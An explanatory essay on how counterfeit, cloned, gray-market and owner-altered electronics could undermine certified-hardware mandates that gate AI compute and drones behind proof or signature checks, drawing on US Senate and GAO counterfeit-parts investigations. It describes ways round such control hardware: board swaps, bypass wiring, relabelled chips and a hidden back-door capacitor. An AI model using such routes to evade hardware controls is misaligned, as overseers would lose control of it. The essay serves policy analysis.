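# Counterfeit and gray-market electronics as a threat to certified-hardware mandates

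## What a certified-hardware mandate is, and how a device can escape its check

Electronic equipment reaches its users through chip makers, assemblers, distributors, brokers and repairers, and some of it is not what the label claims or the law requires. Dealers sell used chips as new, factories copy successful parts, importers print approval marks that no laboratory awarded, and owners alter equipment after they buy it. Buyers and regulators have long treated these practices as problems of reliability, lost revenue and consumer safety.

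Some AI safety researchers propose what amounts to a *certified-hardware mandate*, a rule under which people may sell or use a class of equipment only if it contains approved hardware that enforces a restriction. For example, a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models) might execute only approved programs, or a drone might fly only approved routes. The hardware enforces the restriction through a *proof check*, in which the device verifies a mathematical proof or a cryptographic signature before it carries out a command or runs a program. A *look-alike device* fits and works in place of a certified one but does not perform the proof check. Whether a mandate could keep such devices out depends largely on the electronics trade.

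### The proposal

The most ambitious version comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. They fear that an AI more capable than its overseers will find the hole in any ordinary safeguard, so they propose relying on mathematical proof, because no AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. Finding a proof can be very hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. The checker for the Metamath proof language takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, and people need to trust only the checker and the statement that the proof establishes.

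Four terms carry the design.

- *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is physical equipment that meets such a specification. A GPU of this kind would run proof-carrying code and nothing else.
- A *provable contract* is the gate itself: secure hardware that checks compliance with the specification before a physical action takes place.
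- A *provable meta-contract* governs who may create or change the other contracts, for instance by a fixed voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the first contracts on nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then on the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make those GPUs and the supply chains behind them. Their policy proposal borrows from drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells. The law would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it will not run code without a proof of compliance, after which "the enforcement would be fully automated". Compliance would be ensured by making violations physically impossible, "not by fear of sanctions from a court". Tegmark (2023) added in *Provably Safe AI*, a December talk, that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as untested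 drugs are.

A compliant chip enforces the rule automatically, but the legal duty to build and sell only compliant chips depends on ordinary means of enforcement, such as inspectors, customs officers and fines.

### One gated action, step by step

For example, a delivery drone under such a mandate has a secure chip in its flight controller, the circuit board that reads the sensors and sets the speed of each motor. The chip stores the rule (stay below a certain height and keep out of closed airspace), a small proof checker and the aviation authority's public key.

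1. A planner, human or AI, sends a flight plan. With it comes either a proof that the plan obeys the rule or a permit that the authority has signed.
2. The chip confirms that the proof or permit concerns this plan, this drone and this hour. Yesterday's permit fails here.
3. The chip checks the evidence. For a proof, it goes through the lines one at a time and confirms that each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. For a permit, it runs a calculation with the authority's public key that succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this message.
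4. If everything passes, the chip releases the actuators: it closes the circuit that lets throttle signals reach the motors.
5. If anything fails, the circuit stays open and the propellers do not turn.

Everything depends on step 4. The gate controls the motors only as long as no other path leads to them.

India has tried to require the signature form of this check, under the name No Permission, No Takeoff. Ishwar, in *No-permission, no-takeoff policy*, reported the first compliant flight since the country's drone policy took effect in December 2018. But the 2021 rules did not bring in the mechanism immediately, according to Mondaq's *The Drone Rules 2021 Summary and Key Takeaways*. The National Law Review explained that the government could still require it by notification, after which owners would have six months to comply. Narang (2024) found that India had not done the development and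 validation work needed to adopt the check and was making only minimal efforts against illegal drones. Because regulators struggled to introduce the check at all, India's experience provides little evidence of how well one would work against look-alikes.

If the drone's owner replaces the certified controller with another board that has the same plugs, the drone can take off without a permit. An ordinary multirotor's motor speed controllers take an unsigned throttle signal, either a pulse or a short digital message, so they respond identically to either board. The owner doesn't need to break a cipher or find a flaw in any proof.

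An ordinary controller board can lack the check by default, so a board without it need not come from an underground workshop. *Augmenting Public Key Infrastructure(PKI) to PX4 source code* describes an engineer's project to add the Indian check to PX4, an open-source autopilot, on a controller board called Pixhawk. The project aimed only at Level 0, the lower compliance level, because the Pixhawk had no secure hardware in which to isolate a private key.

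### What the proof covers

A proof about a certified drone controller can establish at most that every command the controller carries out satisfies the rule. To conclude that no drone over a given city will break the rule, one must also know that every drone there is flying on that controller. A theorem prover cannot establish this, because it depends on what happens in shops, workshops and ports.

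Tegmark and Omohundro call the guarantees of compliant hardware "analogous to immutable laws of physics". The comparison is fair for software, since a program on a compliant chip cannot break the chip's rules. It fails for the drone's owner because a provable contract, unlike the laws of physics, holds only on circuit boards that contain it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise another form of this problem when they warn that malicious people can today run open-source models on whatever hardware they can get. Their remedy, that the model "must" run on compliant hardware, relies on the same mandate.

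The wider research programme has the same limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a framework paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system by three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. If the world model assumes that the certified controller stays in the drone, the guarantee holds only if it does. If the world model allows for a swap, the guarantee fails unless something outside the controller makes swaps rare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building verification chains from the hardware level upward as a research aim, but such a chain can begin only after someone has established which hardware is present.

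In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay mostly about the difficulty of modelling the physical world, Andrew Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one a correct proof describes. The wiring might differ, or the machine might contain a back door. He concluded that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he thought the leading AI laboratories were unlikely to accept. His doubts about modelling are a serious objection to a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, but a much weaker one to a drone permit, where the chip only has to verify a signature. The problem of confirming that the machine is the one described applies equally to both.

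So a mandate also needs a *relying party*, a person, machine or network that decides whether to deal with a device based on its identity. For the drone, this could be an air-traffic service that assigns routes, a docking station or an insurer. The relying party can ask for an *attestation*, a signed statement from the device about what it is and what software it runs, given in response to a fresh challenge. The device signs with a *device key*, a secret number stored in its chip, and a look-alike board has no key that the relying party recognises.

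This helps only where the look-alike needs something that the relying party can withhold. A drone that takes off from a field on its own battery needs nothing from a docking station. The same limit applies to one of Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestions, a GPU that stops unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could shut down every chip built to require the tokens by cutting off the supply, but a chip built without the requirement would keep running.

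### Five ways round the check

A device without a working check can reach a user by five routes. All five can be told with the same drone.

| Escape route | With the drone controller | What is false | Does the proof check run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit part | A repairer fits a "new certified" board that is really salvaged or fake | The maker, grade, age or history | Sometimes |
| Open substitute | A shop sells a hobby board under its own name, with the same plugs | Nothing | No |
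| Forged mark | An importer sells a whole drone with a copied approval mark | The claim that somebody approved it | Usually not |
| Altered device | The owner rewrites the software or solders a wire past the secure chip | Nothing at the time of sale | Not any more |
| Gray-market device | A trader brings in the maker's own board, built for another country | Nothing about the board itself | Depends on the version |

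Only counterfeit parts and forged marks depend on deceiving the buyer, so in those cases a better test or label serves the buyer's interest. Someone who buys an open substitute or alters their own drone knows what they have and may want it for that reason. A regulator cannot count on such people to report it, and has to work through the seller or something else the device needs.

Legislators can ban most of this. India's *Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025*, which the Ministry of Civil Aviation published for comment that September, would forbid anyone to make, sell, transfer or operate a drone without the prescribed safety and security features, or to modify or impair those features. It would also bar the sale of unregistered drones and flight without third-party insurance, so the registry and the insurer could act as relying parties. The bill would not apply to the armed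 forces and leaves room for other exemptions, so drones without the features would still exist lawfully. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the hobby controller, because it applies to unmanned aircraft systems, and a bare circuit board in a shop is not obviously one until somebody bolts it into a frame.

### Counterfeit, clone and gray-market goods

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. They describe how a product came to be on sale and what its seller claimed about it, not whether it performs a proof check.

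A *counterfeit part* is one whose maker, grade, age or history the seller misrepresents. Physically authentic parts are the hard case. For example, a scrap dealer might remove a secure chip made in the approved factory from a crashed drone, clean it and sell it as new. The chip has the right maker and circuit, and it may still respond correctly to a challenge using its device key. It is counterfeit because the dealer lied about its history, and nobody knows who had access to it or what they did to it. A test that checks only whether the chip is authentic will pass it.

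A *clone* is a chip that another company makes to behave like an existing one, whether or not it carries the original's name. A factory might make a batch of clones and sell half to a trader who offers them under the factory's own brand. These are *functional substitutes*, parts sold openly under their own name that can replace another in the same circuit, and selling them may be lawful. If a second trader buys the other half and prints the original maker's name on them, those chips are counterfeit. No measurement of the silicon could distinguish the two halves, and if the clone lacks the proof check, chips from either half let the drone fly without a permit.

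The *gray market* is trade in genuine goods outside the channels that their maker or the law has authorized. Suppose the approved manufacturer also supplies a country that has no mandate, and ships its boards there with the check switched off. If a reseller imports those boards into a country with the mandate, they are look-alike devices even though they are genuine, unaltered and correctly labelled. An unauthorized dealer might also resell the version with the check intact, which would break a distribution contract but not the safety rule. A customs officer who finds gray-market goods therefore learns little about the check until she knows which version she has found.

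### Supply chains in the original proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss the supply chain mostly in an appendix of open research problems, and they acknowledge that parts of the whole scheme do not yet exist. Their example of a threat is a hidden capacitor that an attacker adds to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. They would prevent this through "provably protected manufacturing and provenance after manufacture", meaning a factory whose processes carry proofs and a record of each chip's path after it leaves. They would also like chips that inspectors can examine easily, with a high and provable chance of finding a dangerous flaw.

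Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper detection for devices already in use. Sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration or electric and magnetic fields would detect an attempt to open the device, which would then erase its cryptographic keys, a step known as *zeroisation*, or burn out a fuse to disable itself. They point to Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate key-storing area on Apple's chips, and Intel's Software Guard Extensions as existing steps in this direction. They concede that an enemy who only wants to disable the equipment can trigger the self-destruction on purpose.

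All of these measures protect a certified device against someone who wants to corrupt it. Tamper detection suits the altered drone, provided the sensors cover the part of the board where the wire bypasses the secure chip. Provenance records would help with the salvaged chip and the re-imported board if a buyer or a relying party consulted them. None of the measures affects the hobby board, because it never passed through the protected factory, it has no keys to erase, and the owner who installs it can set the certified controller aside intact.

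Omohundro came close to this point in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He expected a difficult period in which older systems, designed without verified safety, would remain open to attack. He thought the risk would be highest before his intended end state was reached, which requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

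## How used and rejected chips are made to look new

The chips on a discarded circuit board often still work, and there is a large trade in removing, cleaning and reselling them. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) describes that trade in detail. It is the record of a hearing that the Senate Armed Services Committee held in November 2011, after suspect parts had turned up in American military aircraft. One witness, Thomas Sharpe, was vice president of SMT Corporation, which sells obsolete components and tests them in an affiliated laboratory. He had watched the work in July 2008 on a visit to Shenzhen and Shantou, two cities in southern China.

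### From the scrap heap to the catalogue

The chip arrives in Shantou in a shipment of electronic waste from the United States or elsewhere. Workers there take the boards apart by hand or burn the chips off them. Sharpe saw people washing loose chips in a river and drying them on the bank, and women and children sorting sackfuls on the pavement, where the monsoon rain rinsed them. The chip's metal legs may be bent or crusted with solder, and its top still carries the maker's logo, a part number and a *date code*, which shows when the factory made it.

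Refurbishers wash the chips' legs in acid and sand the old print off the top. Sanding leaves scratches, so they often cover the surface with a new black coating, called *black topping*. Then they print or laser-etch new markings, which may show a recent date, or a higher speed or wider temperature range than the maker specified. At the hearing, Senator John McCain read out a *BusinessWeek* report in which a dealer near Shantou, Lu Weilong, admitted that his workers relabelled ordinary commercial chips as military ones. The dates were also false, because the chips came off boards from the 1980s and 1990s while customers wanted parts made after 2000.

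False dates could help old chips pass as compliant under a certified-hardware mandate. Suppose the law required a proof check in every drone controller chip made from 2030 onwards. A refurbisher could print "2031" on a discarded 2025 chip that fits the same circuit, and it would look compliant. Salvageable old chips would be most plentiful in the mandate's early years, when nearly all discarded equipment would predate the rule.

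From Shantou the chips go to dealers in Shenzhen's component markets or to websites where brokers list parts. Chips come on long reels of tape, and buyers often test a few from the beginning, middle and end, so a dealer can pass the test by splicing genuine chips into those places. In one case that the Senate Armed Services Committee traced, a Chinese supplier sent a distributor 18 sample chips, which passed as authentic, and then sold another 10,000. The final buyer accepted those without further testing, and they turned out to be suspect.

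Many refurbished chips work when they arrive, which makes them hard to reject, but the damage shows later. Moisture that enters the package during washing separates its layers, and the heat used to remove a chip from its board can weaken the circuit. Xilinx, a chip maker whose products refurbishers had re-marked, told the committee that it would be "next to impossible to predict" how much longer such a part would last.

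### Honest refurbishment and fraud

Much of this work involves no deception until the final sale. In Shenzhen, Sharpe's interpreter read him cards in the display cases that described how heavily each part had been refurbished. The interpreter said local manufacturers knowingly bought these parts because they cost 70% less than authentic ones, and accepted that up to 15% might not work. People in Shantou regarded the business as a green initiative. The fraud began when sellers told foreign brokers that the same parts were new and unused.

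Some reuse is open at every stage. Framework, an American company, makes laptops that owners can repair themselves. CNA's *Smaller phone and laptop makers dig in for years of memory scarcity* reported in September 2026 that some Framework customers now install memory salvaged from older machines. Sanding off a date code is harder to defend, since a buyer who knows that a chip is used gains nothing from having the date removed.

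Honest labeling in the display case would not satisfy a mandate, because an old chip without the proof check still breaks the rule.

### Would the proof check survive?

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeit chips into seven classes. It covers reliability and security in general, but for each class we can also ask what would happen to a proof check built into the chip.

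- *Recycled* chips come off used boards, and sellers pass them off as new. Like the secure chip from the crashed drone, they keep any check and device key they were made with. A chip older than the mandate never had either.
- *Re-marked* chips carry false print. If the refurbisher only raised the grade, the check is intact. If the print hides a different chip or an earlier version, there may be no check at all.
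- *Overproduced* chips are extras that a factory makes beyond its contract and sells on the side. They follow the genuine design, so they contain the check, but they would lack a recognised device key if the designer installs keys at a later stage.
- *Out-of-specification or defective* chips failed the maker's tests, and somebody sold them anyway. The check works if the fault lies elsewhere. A fault in the checker itself could make the chip refuse every command or accept every command.
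- *Cloned* chips copy a design, through reverse engineering or stolen design files. An exact copy reproduces the check, but a cloner can leave it out.
- *Tampered* chips contain a deliberate change to the silicon, the package or the built-in software. The check may be the very thing that the attacker changed.
- Parts with *forged documentation* come with false certificates or revision histories. The paper changes nothing in the chip, but it can present a chip that never had the check as an approved one.

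Guin and colleagues attribute more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and re-marked parts. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) puts recycled chips alone at more than 80% of the counterfeit market. By either figure, most known counterfeits are real chips with a false history, and most would keep any check their makers had built in. However, these figures may make the mandate look less vulnerable to counterfeits than it is. Guin and colleagues note that existing test standards deal mainly with recycled and re-marked parts, so inspectors may find fewer clones partly because they are less equipped to recognise them.

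### GAO's undercover purchase

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the online market by buying from it between August 2011 and February 2012. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how GAO invented a company with an owner, employees, addresses, a website and an entry in the federal register of contractors, then applied to join three online trading platforms. One admitted the company although some documents were missing, another admitted it after it supplied the documents and made-up business references, and the third rejected it. None of the platforms contacted the references.

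GAO asked for new parts in their original packaging. Some requests gave authentic part numbers for rare or obsolete military-grade parts, some gave authentic numbers with a date after production had ended, and some gave numbers that belonged to no real part. Of the 396 vendors that responded, 334 were in China, 25 in the United States and 37 in other countries. For each order, GAO chose the first of the cheapest vendors to supply enough information for payment. It bought 16 parts this way from 13 vendors, all in China. Each "part" was an order of several chips under one number. GAO warned that such a sample cannot show how common counterfeits are.

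The laboratory classified all 12 orders placed under authentic part numbers as "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term an independent tester can use, since by industry convention only the manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit. The laboratory was Sharpe's own company, SMT, which makes most of its money selling parts and so could gain from distrust of other dealers. But manufacturers' records support several of its findings. For example, two orders of memory chips carried date codes of 2006 and 2007, although the manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003.

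For the other four orders, GAO had changed the portion of a real part number that specifies performance, so that no such part existed. Forty vendors offered to supply the non-existent parts. GAO bought from four of them, and all four sent parts. GAO acknowledged that the vendors might have ignored the invalid portion of the number. When GAO invented a number not based on any real part, one vendor still offered to supply it, but GAO did not buy from that vendor. Under a mandate, a buyer who asked vendors like these for the certified version of a chip would probably receive a chip marked with that version's number, whether or not it was that version.

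### What the tests found

SMT applied up to nine tests to each of the 12 orders. Inspectors began by looking for scratches, bent legs, smudged logos and tops that were a different colour from the undersides. They wiped the print with mineral spirits and alcohol, and the surface with acetone, because a false coating may dissolve when a factory finish would not. Dynasolve, a stronger chemical, attacks coatings that resist acetone, and in one order it uncovered another manufacturer's name and part number.

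A scanning electron microscope shows the surface at far higher magnification and can reveal the marks of grinding. *X-ray fluorescence* identifies the elements in a material from the X-rays each one gives off. Military rules required at least 3% lead in the metal of the legs, and SMT found no lead in six orders. With an ordinary X-ray image, an inspector can see the *die*, the small piece of silicon that carries the circuit, and the fine wires attached to it without opening the package. Ideally the inspector compares this image with one of a known genuine part. If none is available, as may happen with obsolete chips, the inspector compares chips within the order, which should all look alike. Finally, SMT cut or dissolved the packages of some samples to read the markings on the die.

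The orders fared as follows.

| Test | Failed | Passed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanning electron microscope | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening the package | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Solvents and scraping | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| X-ray image | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Dynasolve | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Package dimensions | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Solderability | 1 | 11 | 0 |

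Every order passed at least two tests, and together they passed 45 of the 94 tests that SMT ran. A buyer who only measured the packages, took X-ray images and checked that the legs would take solder would have accepted eight of the 12 orders. One order of memory chips passed six of its nine tests, including the inspection of the die. It failed because its surfaces were different colours, solvent removed the print and a microscope showed grinding.

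Four of the orders were for that same memory chip. The die passed inspection in three of them, but in the fourth SMT found a competitor's die, with a different part number, under the label GAO had asked for. If the genuine chip had contained a proof check, three vendors would have delivered it and one would have delivered a look-alike, and the buyer could not have told them apart by the print.

None of the nine tests involved switching a chip on. An inspector could find a missing proof check by sending the chip a command with an invalid signature and seeing whether the chip carries it out. This would expose a clone that lacks the check, or an old chip marked with a new date. It could miss a tampered chip that rejects invalid commands until it receives a secret trigger, like the chip with the hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro describe.

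Guin's *Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit ICs* also lists excessive test times, high costs, low detection rates and a lack of automation among the limits of physical tests. According to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), most existing methods address only one class of counterfeit. Refurbishers also change their methods. Sharpe told the senators that his company had documented a coating that acetone does not remove, a way to erase markings without any new coating, and a way to recondition the tops of ceramic parts. Visual inspection caught the parts in all 12 of GAO's orders, but GAO bought them from low bidders and had specialists inspect them. Sharpe thought that most open-market suppliers were already unable to detect many of the newer techniques in-house.

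Chip designers can make used parts easier to recognise. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Threat of Supply Chain Insecurity*, Tehranipoor, one of Guin's co-authors, recommends an "odometer", a very cheap circuit that records whether a chip has run and for how long. Guin points out that on-chip sensors cannot help with parts already on the market. A mandate would require new chips anyway, so designers could add the odometer alongside the proof check. The odometer would then reveal whether a certified chip had been used, but chips made before the mandate would have neither the odometer nor the proof check.

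### The memory shortage of 2026

More counterfeit chips appear when chips are in short supply. In a white paper, the anti-counterfeiting task force of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip makers, links the spread of counterfeits since the mid-1990s partly to the dot-com boom and later periods of strong demand, when delivery times lengthened and prices rose. The same conditions returned with the memory shortage of 2026. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones, rose 93 to 98% in the first quarter alone, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by CNA.

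Computer memory usually comes as a module, a small circuit board that carries several chips. Desktop modules often have a metal heat spreader that hides the chips from the buyer. DDR5 is the current generation, newer than DDR4 and DDR2. *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam* (Thubron, 2026) describes a laptop module with a Samsung label and chips marked as SK Hynix parts. A Japanese buyer cut one of the chips open and found plastic or fibreglass instead of silicon. At least one such module had appeared on Yahoo Auctions as untested "junk" with no returns. Earlier, one Amazon customer received DDR2 modules glued to metal weights. Another bought DDR4 modules under DDR5 heat spreaders. Amazon itself sold and shipped those DDR4 modules, apparently after a fraudulent return.

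A fake from August came closer to the methods Sharpe saw in Shantou. According to 3DMGame's *内存造假新套路！使用DDR4颗粒伪装DDR5* (2026), somebody sanded Micron DDR4 chips, laser-etched the code of a real Micron DDR5 chip on them and soldered them to a DDR5 board under a Kingston heat spreader. The packages were the same size, but the contacts underneath were in the wrong places. The module did not work, according to Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026). Both reports rest on one buyer's post on X, so they show that the trick exists but offer little evidence of how common it is.

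Two module makers, V-Color and G.Skill, have reported copies of their complete products. In Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales* (2026), a V-Color spokesperson said that the copied boards and heat spreaders looked identical to the company's and that sales to some clients had fallen. V-Color had never held a copy and did not know which chips were inside. Tom's Hardware thought that the boards were fairly easy to produce but that memory chips were scarce, and that a forger might get them second-hand.

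Some brands and buyers now take precautions. Corsair, another module maker, moved some of its DDR5 products into sealed clear packaging with a label that tears on opening. Jolla, a Finnish phone maker, stress-tests samples from every batch of memory it receives to find refurbished chips sold as new, according to CNA. Jolla pays for this testing because it would be responsible for phones that fail. Customers would have no such failures to complain about if a phone's chips worked but lacked a required proof check.

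## Counterfeit parts in weapons and industry, and the rules that followed

Some parts sold in Shenzhen have ended up in American weapons. In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee, led by Carl Levin and John McCain, announced an investigation into how they got there. Its staff asked several large defense contractors, and some of the laboratories that tested parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. They reported about 1,800 cases involving more than 1 million parts from more than 650 companies.

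The staff then chose a little over 100 cases and traced each one back through purchase orders and invoices as far as they could. More than 70% of the parts they traced led to China (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). The next largest sources were the United Kingdom and Canada, though in several instances companies there had only resold Chinese parts. The full account is in the committee's report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012).

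These figures cover only what some contractors noticed and were willing to disclose, so they don't give a rate of counterfeiting. The 70% is a share of the cases that the committee's staff picked. China refused visas to the staff, so most of the supply chains they traced end with a trading company in Shenzhen, and nobody established who had made or refurbished the parts.

### Three chains, owner by owner

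At the hearing in November 2011, the Senate Armed Services Committee presented three cases in detail.

| Equipment | Owners, from the earliest known | When a company in the chain first knew | When the armed forces knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in the night-vision and targeting unit of the Navy's SH-60B helicopter | Huajie Electronics (Shenzhen); Pivotal Electronics (UK); E-Warehouse (California); Thomson Broadcast (Massachusetts); Technology Conservation Group; Texas Spectrum Electronics; Raytheon; the Navy | After July 2010 | September 2011 |
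| Memory chips in cockpit displays of the Air Force's C-27J transport | Hong Dark Electronic Trade (Shenzhen); Global IC Trading Group (California); L-3 Display Systems; Alenia Aeronautica; L-3 Integrated Systems; the Air Force | November 2010 | September 2011 |
| Chips in the ice detector of the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft | An affiliate of A Access Electronics (Shenzhen); Abacus Technologies (Florida); Tandex Test Labs (California); BAE Systems; Boeing; the Navy | January 2010 at the latest | August 2011 |

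In April 2008, Thomson Broadcast bought the transistors that ended up in the helicopter filters. It later sent them off as electronic scrap among 72 pounds of surplus stock. Technology Conservation Group, a recycler and distributor, received the scrap and sold the transistors as new to Texas Spectrum in July 2010 because they had arrived in what looked like their original packaging. It then offered more of the same lot to two other customers, and both refused. A laboratory working for one of them told the recycler that the parts were suspect, but the recycler did not tell Texas Spectrum. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not Fairchild parts.

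Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee. According to the Navy, a failed filter could disable the targeting unit, which the helicopter needed to use its Hellfire missiles against ships. One of the three affected units had gone to the USS Gridley in the Pacific.

The cockpit displays show pilots the engine status, fuel level and warning messages. Their memory chips, marked as Samsung parts, came from the supplier that had picked its own 18 samples for testing. During 2010 the chip's failure rate in L-3 Display Systems' own plant rose from 8.5% to 27%, and one chip failed on a military aircraft. A laboratory then found that the tops of the chips had been recoated. By that time L-3 had installed chips from the lot in more than 500 display units, according to the hearing record. Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoting the committee's later report, puts the number at more than 400.

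L-3 Display Systems told its customer, Alenia, about the suspect parts in December 2010. It also filed a report with the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database through which agencies and contractors warn each other about bad parts. Alenia did not tell L-3 Integrated Systems, the sister division that held the Air Force contract. The Air Force did not learn of the problem until September 19, 2011, the day before the committee's staff were due to meet its program office. Ralph DeNino, L-3's head of procurement, told the senators that the company had no process for alerting its divisions.

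L-3 also had not asked what else Hong Dark had supplied. The committee found that nearly 30 shipments from Hong Dark, containing more than 28,000 parts, had reached L-3 divisions through the same Californian distributor. At least 14,000 of those parts were already suspect. The Air Force later estimated that Hong Dark had put about 84,000 suspect parts into the defense supply chain. DeNino pointed out that maintenance records for the C-27J showed no abnormal failures, and L-3 planned to replace the chips during scheduled maintenance.

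BAE Systems had hired Tandex to find about 300 chips for the P-8A and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent the rest without inspecting them. In December 2009 an ice detector failed on Boeing's flight line, and one of the chips was found loose inside it. Others from the lot had bent legs and inconsistent markings, and parts that should have been identical differed in size. In January 2010 BAE told Boeing that the chips were "unacceptable for use" and recommended replacing them.

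Boeing's commercial division builds the basic aircraft and sells it to the defense division, which installs the military equipment. The commercial engineers saw no safety risk in the ice detector, which was optional equipment. They classed the fault as needing no action and decided the module could stay until it needed repair for another reason. Their procedures did not require them to notify anybody of such a decision. In August 2011, after the committee had begun asking, Boeing finally told the Navy in a message marked "Priority: Critical".

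The engineers had asked whether the part was safe enough to fly with, and their answer may have been reasonable for an optional ice detector. Under a certified-hardware mandate, the question would be whether it was the approved part.

### Why the parts got through

The core difficulty, according to Levin, is that a manufacturer may make a chip for 18 months, while the weapon that uses it serves for 18 years or longer. Military customers have little power to keep a production line open because defense and civil aviation together account for less than 1.5% of semiconductor sales, according to L-3. When the manufacturer and its authorized dealers run out, the contractor can redesign the circuit or look for old stock from an *independent distributor*, a parts dealer that has no contract with the original manufacturer. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who directed the Missile Defense Agency,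 called the cost of redesign prohibitive.

His agency had found about 1,300 counterfeit parts in seven incidents since 2006, all from distributors the manufacturers had not authorized. When its inspectors visited 51 such distributors, they rated 61% as a moderate or high risk, partly because of poor stock records and missing proof of where parts came from. McCain said some intermediaries were little more than a desk and a phone. One distributor, VisionTech Components, sold counterfeits imported from China to more than 1,000 buyers between 2006 and 2010, including major defense contractors.

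A mandate would face the same difficulty after a few years. If the maker of an approved drone controller stopped producing it, owners of working drones would need replacements and would buy them from whoever had some.

Testing varied widely among companies. Some laboratories dissolved coatings and opened packages, while other companies accepted parts after a basic functional test. Companies that tested parts could still examine the wrong chips, as L-3's distributor did when it let the seller choose the sample.

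Contractors also had little financial reason to look harder for counterfeits. In September 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned of suspect memory chips in the mission computers of its THAAD missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles. Honeywell had bought the chips from an independent distributor and sold the finished computers to Lockheed Martin. Replacing the chips cost nearly $2.7 million, which the government paid. Levin explained that the government reimburses the contractor's expenses under a cost-plus contract like this one, and could refuse only by proving that the contractor knew the parts were counterfeit. O'Reilly added that the ten-year-old contract lacked the clause his agency had since adopted, though he could still consider the episode when setting Lockheed's award fee.

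Contractors were stricter with their own suppliers. Raytheon's standard terms made the seller pay to repair or replace defective goods, and BAE's terms also allowed it to charge the seller. Some suppliers accepted the cost without dispute. O'Reilly said that in five of the Missile Defense Agency's seven incidents, the supplier made the repair at its own expense.

GIDEP also received few reports, only 271 in 2009 and 2010 combined. Even if each had concerned a different case on the committee's list, they would have covered only 15% of the 1,800 cases. One explanation, according to DeNino, was that GIDEP handles defects of every kind and was not designed for counterfeits. In each of the three cases above, the Department of Defense did not know about the parts until the committee investigated.

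### Section 818

Levin and McCain turned the findings into an amendment to the annual defense authorization act, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011, less than eight weeks after the hearing. Their amendment, section 818 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2011), required the Pentagon to define "counterfeit electronic part" to include used parts sold as new, and to write procurement rules with four main duties.

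- **Sources.** Whenever possible, contractors and subcontractors at every level must buy parts that are in production or in stock from the original manufacturer, an authorized dealer, or a *trusted supplier* that buys only from those two. For parts no longer available that way, they must use a trusted supplier. Anything bought elsewhere requires notice to the department, inspection and testing.
- **Detection.** Larger contractors must run a system for finding counterfeits, which the department reviews. It covers training, testing, quarantine and *traceability*, the ability to follow a part back through each owner to its manufacturer. Contractors must pass the requirements down to their subcontractors.
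- **Costs.** Those contractors are responsible for counterfeits in what they deliver, and they may not charge the government for the parts or for replacing them.
- **Reporting.** Any contractor or subcontractor that has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it in writing within 60 days, both to the authorities and to GIDEP. In return, the law protects a company that made a reasonable effort to check from civil liability for the report itself.

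Levin had wanted port inspectors to examine every shipment of electronic parts from China until the department had a certification system. Congress instead required only that the Secretary of Homeland Security develop a risk-based method for choosing which imported parts, from any country, to examine.

The law also raised the penalties for trafficking in counterfeit military goods. An individual could face a fine of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison, and a second offense could bring 30 years. But the offense requires a counterfeit trademark. A trader who sells a clone under the clone maker's own name commits no crime under this provision, and neither does one who repackages genuine goods without meaning to deceive. The provision would therefore not cover a controller board that lacks the proof check and is sold openly. To punish such sales, legislators would have to make it an offense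 to sell a board without the check, as India's draft drone bill tries to do.

Section 818 gave the Pentagon until late September 2012, 270 days, to revise its rules. The Department of Defense (2014) put the rule on detection systems into effect on May 6, 2014, more than 19 months late. A rule on sources followed in August 2016, almost four years late, in which the Department of Defense (2016) replaced the term "trusted supplier" with "contractor-approved supplier". The new term is more accurate, since the law lets contractors choose additional suppliers themselves if they take responsibility for the parts and allow officials to audit their choices.

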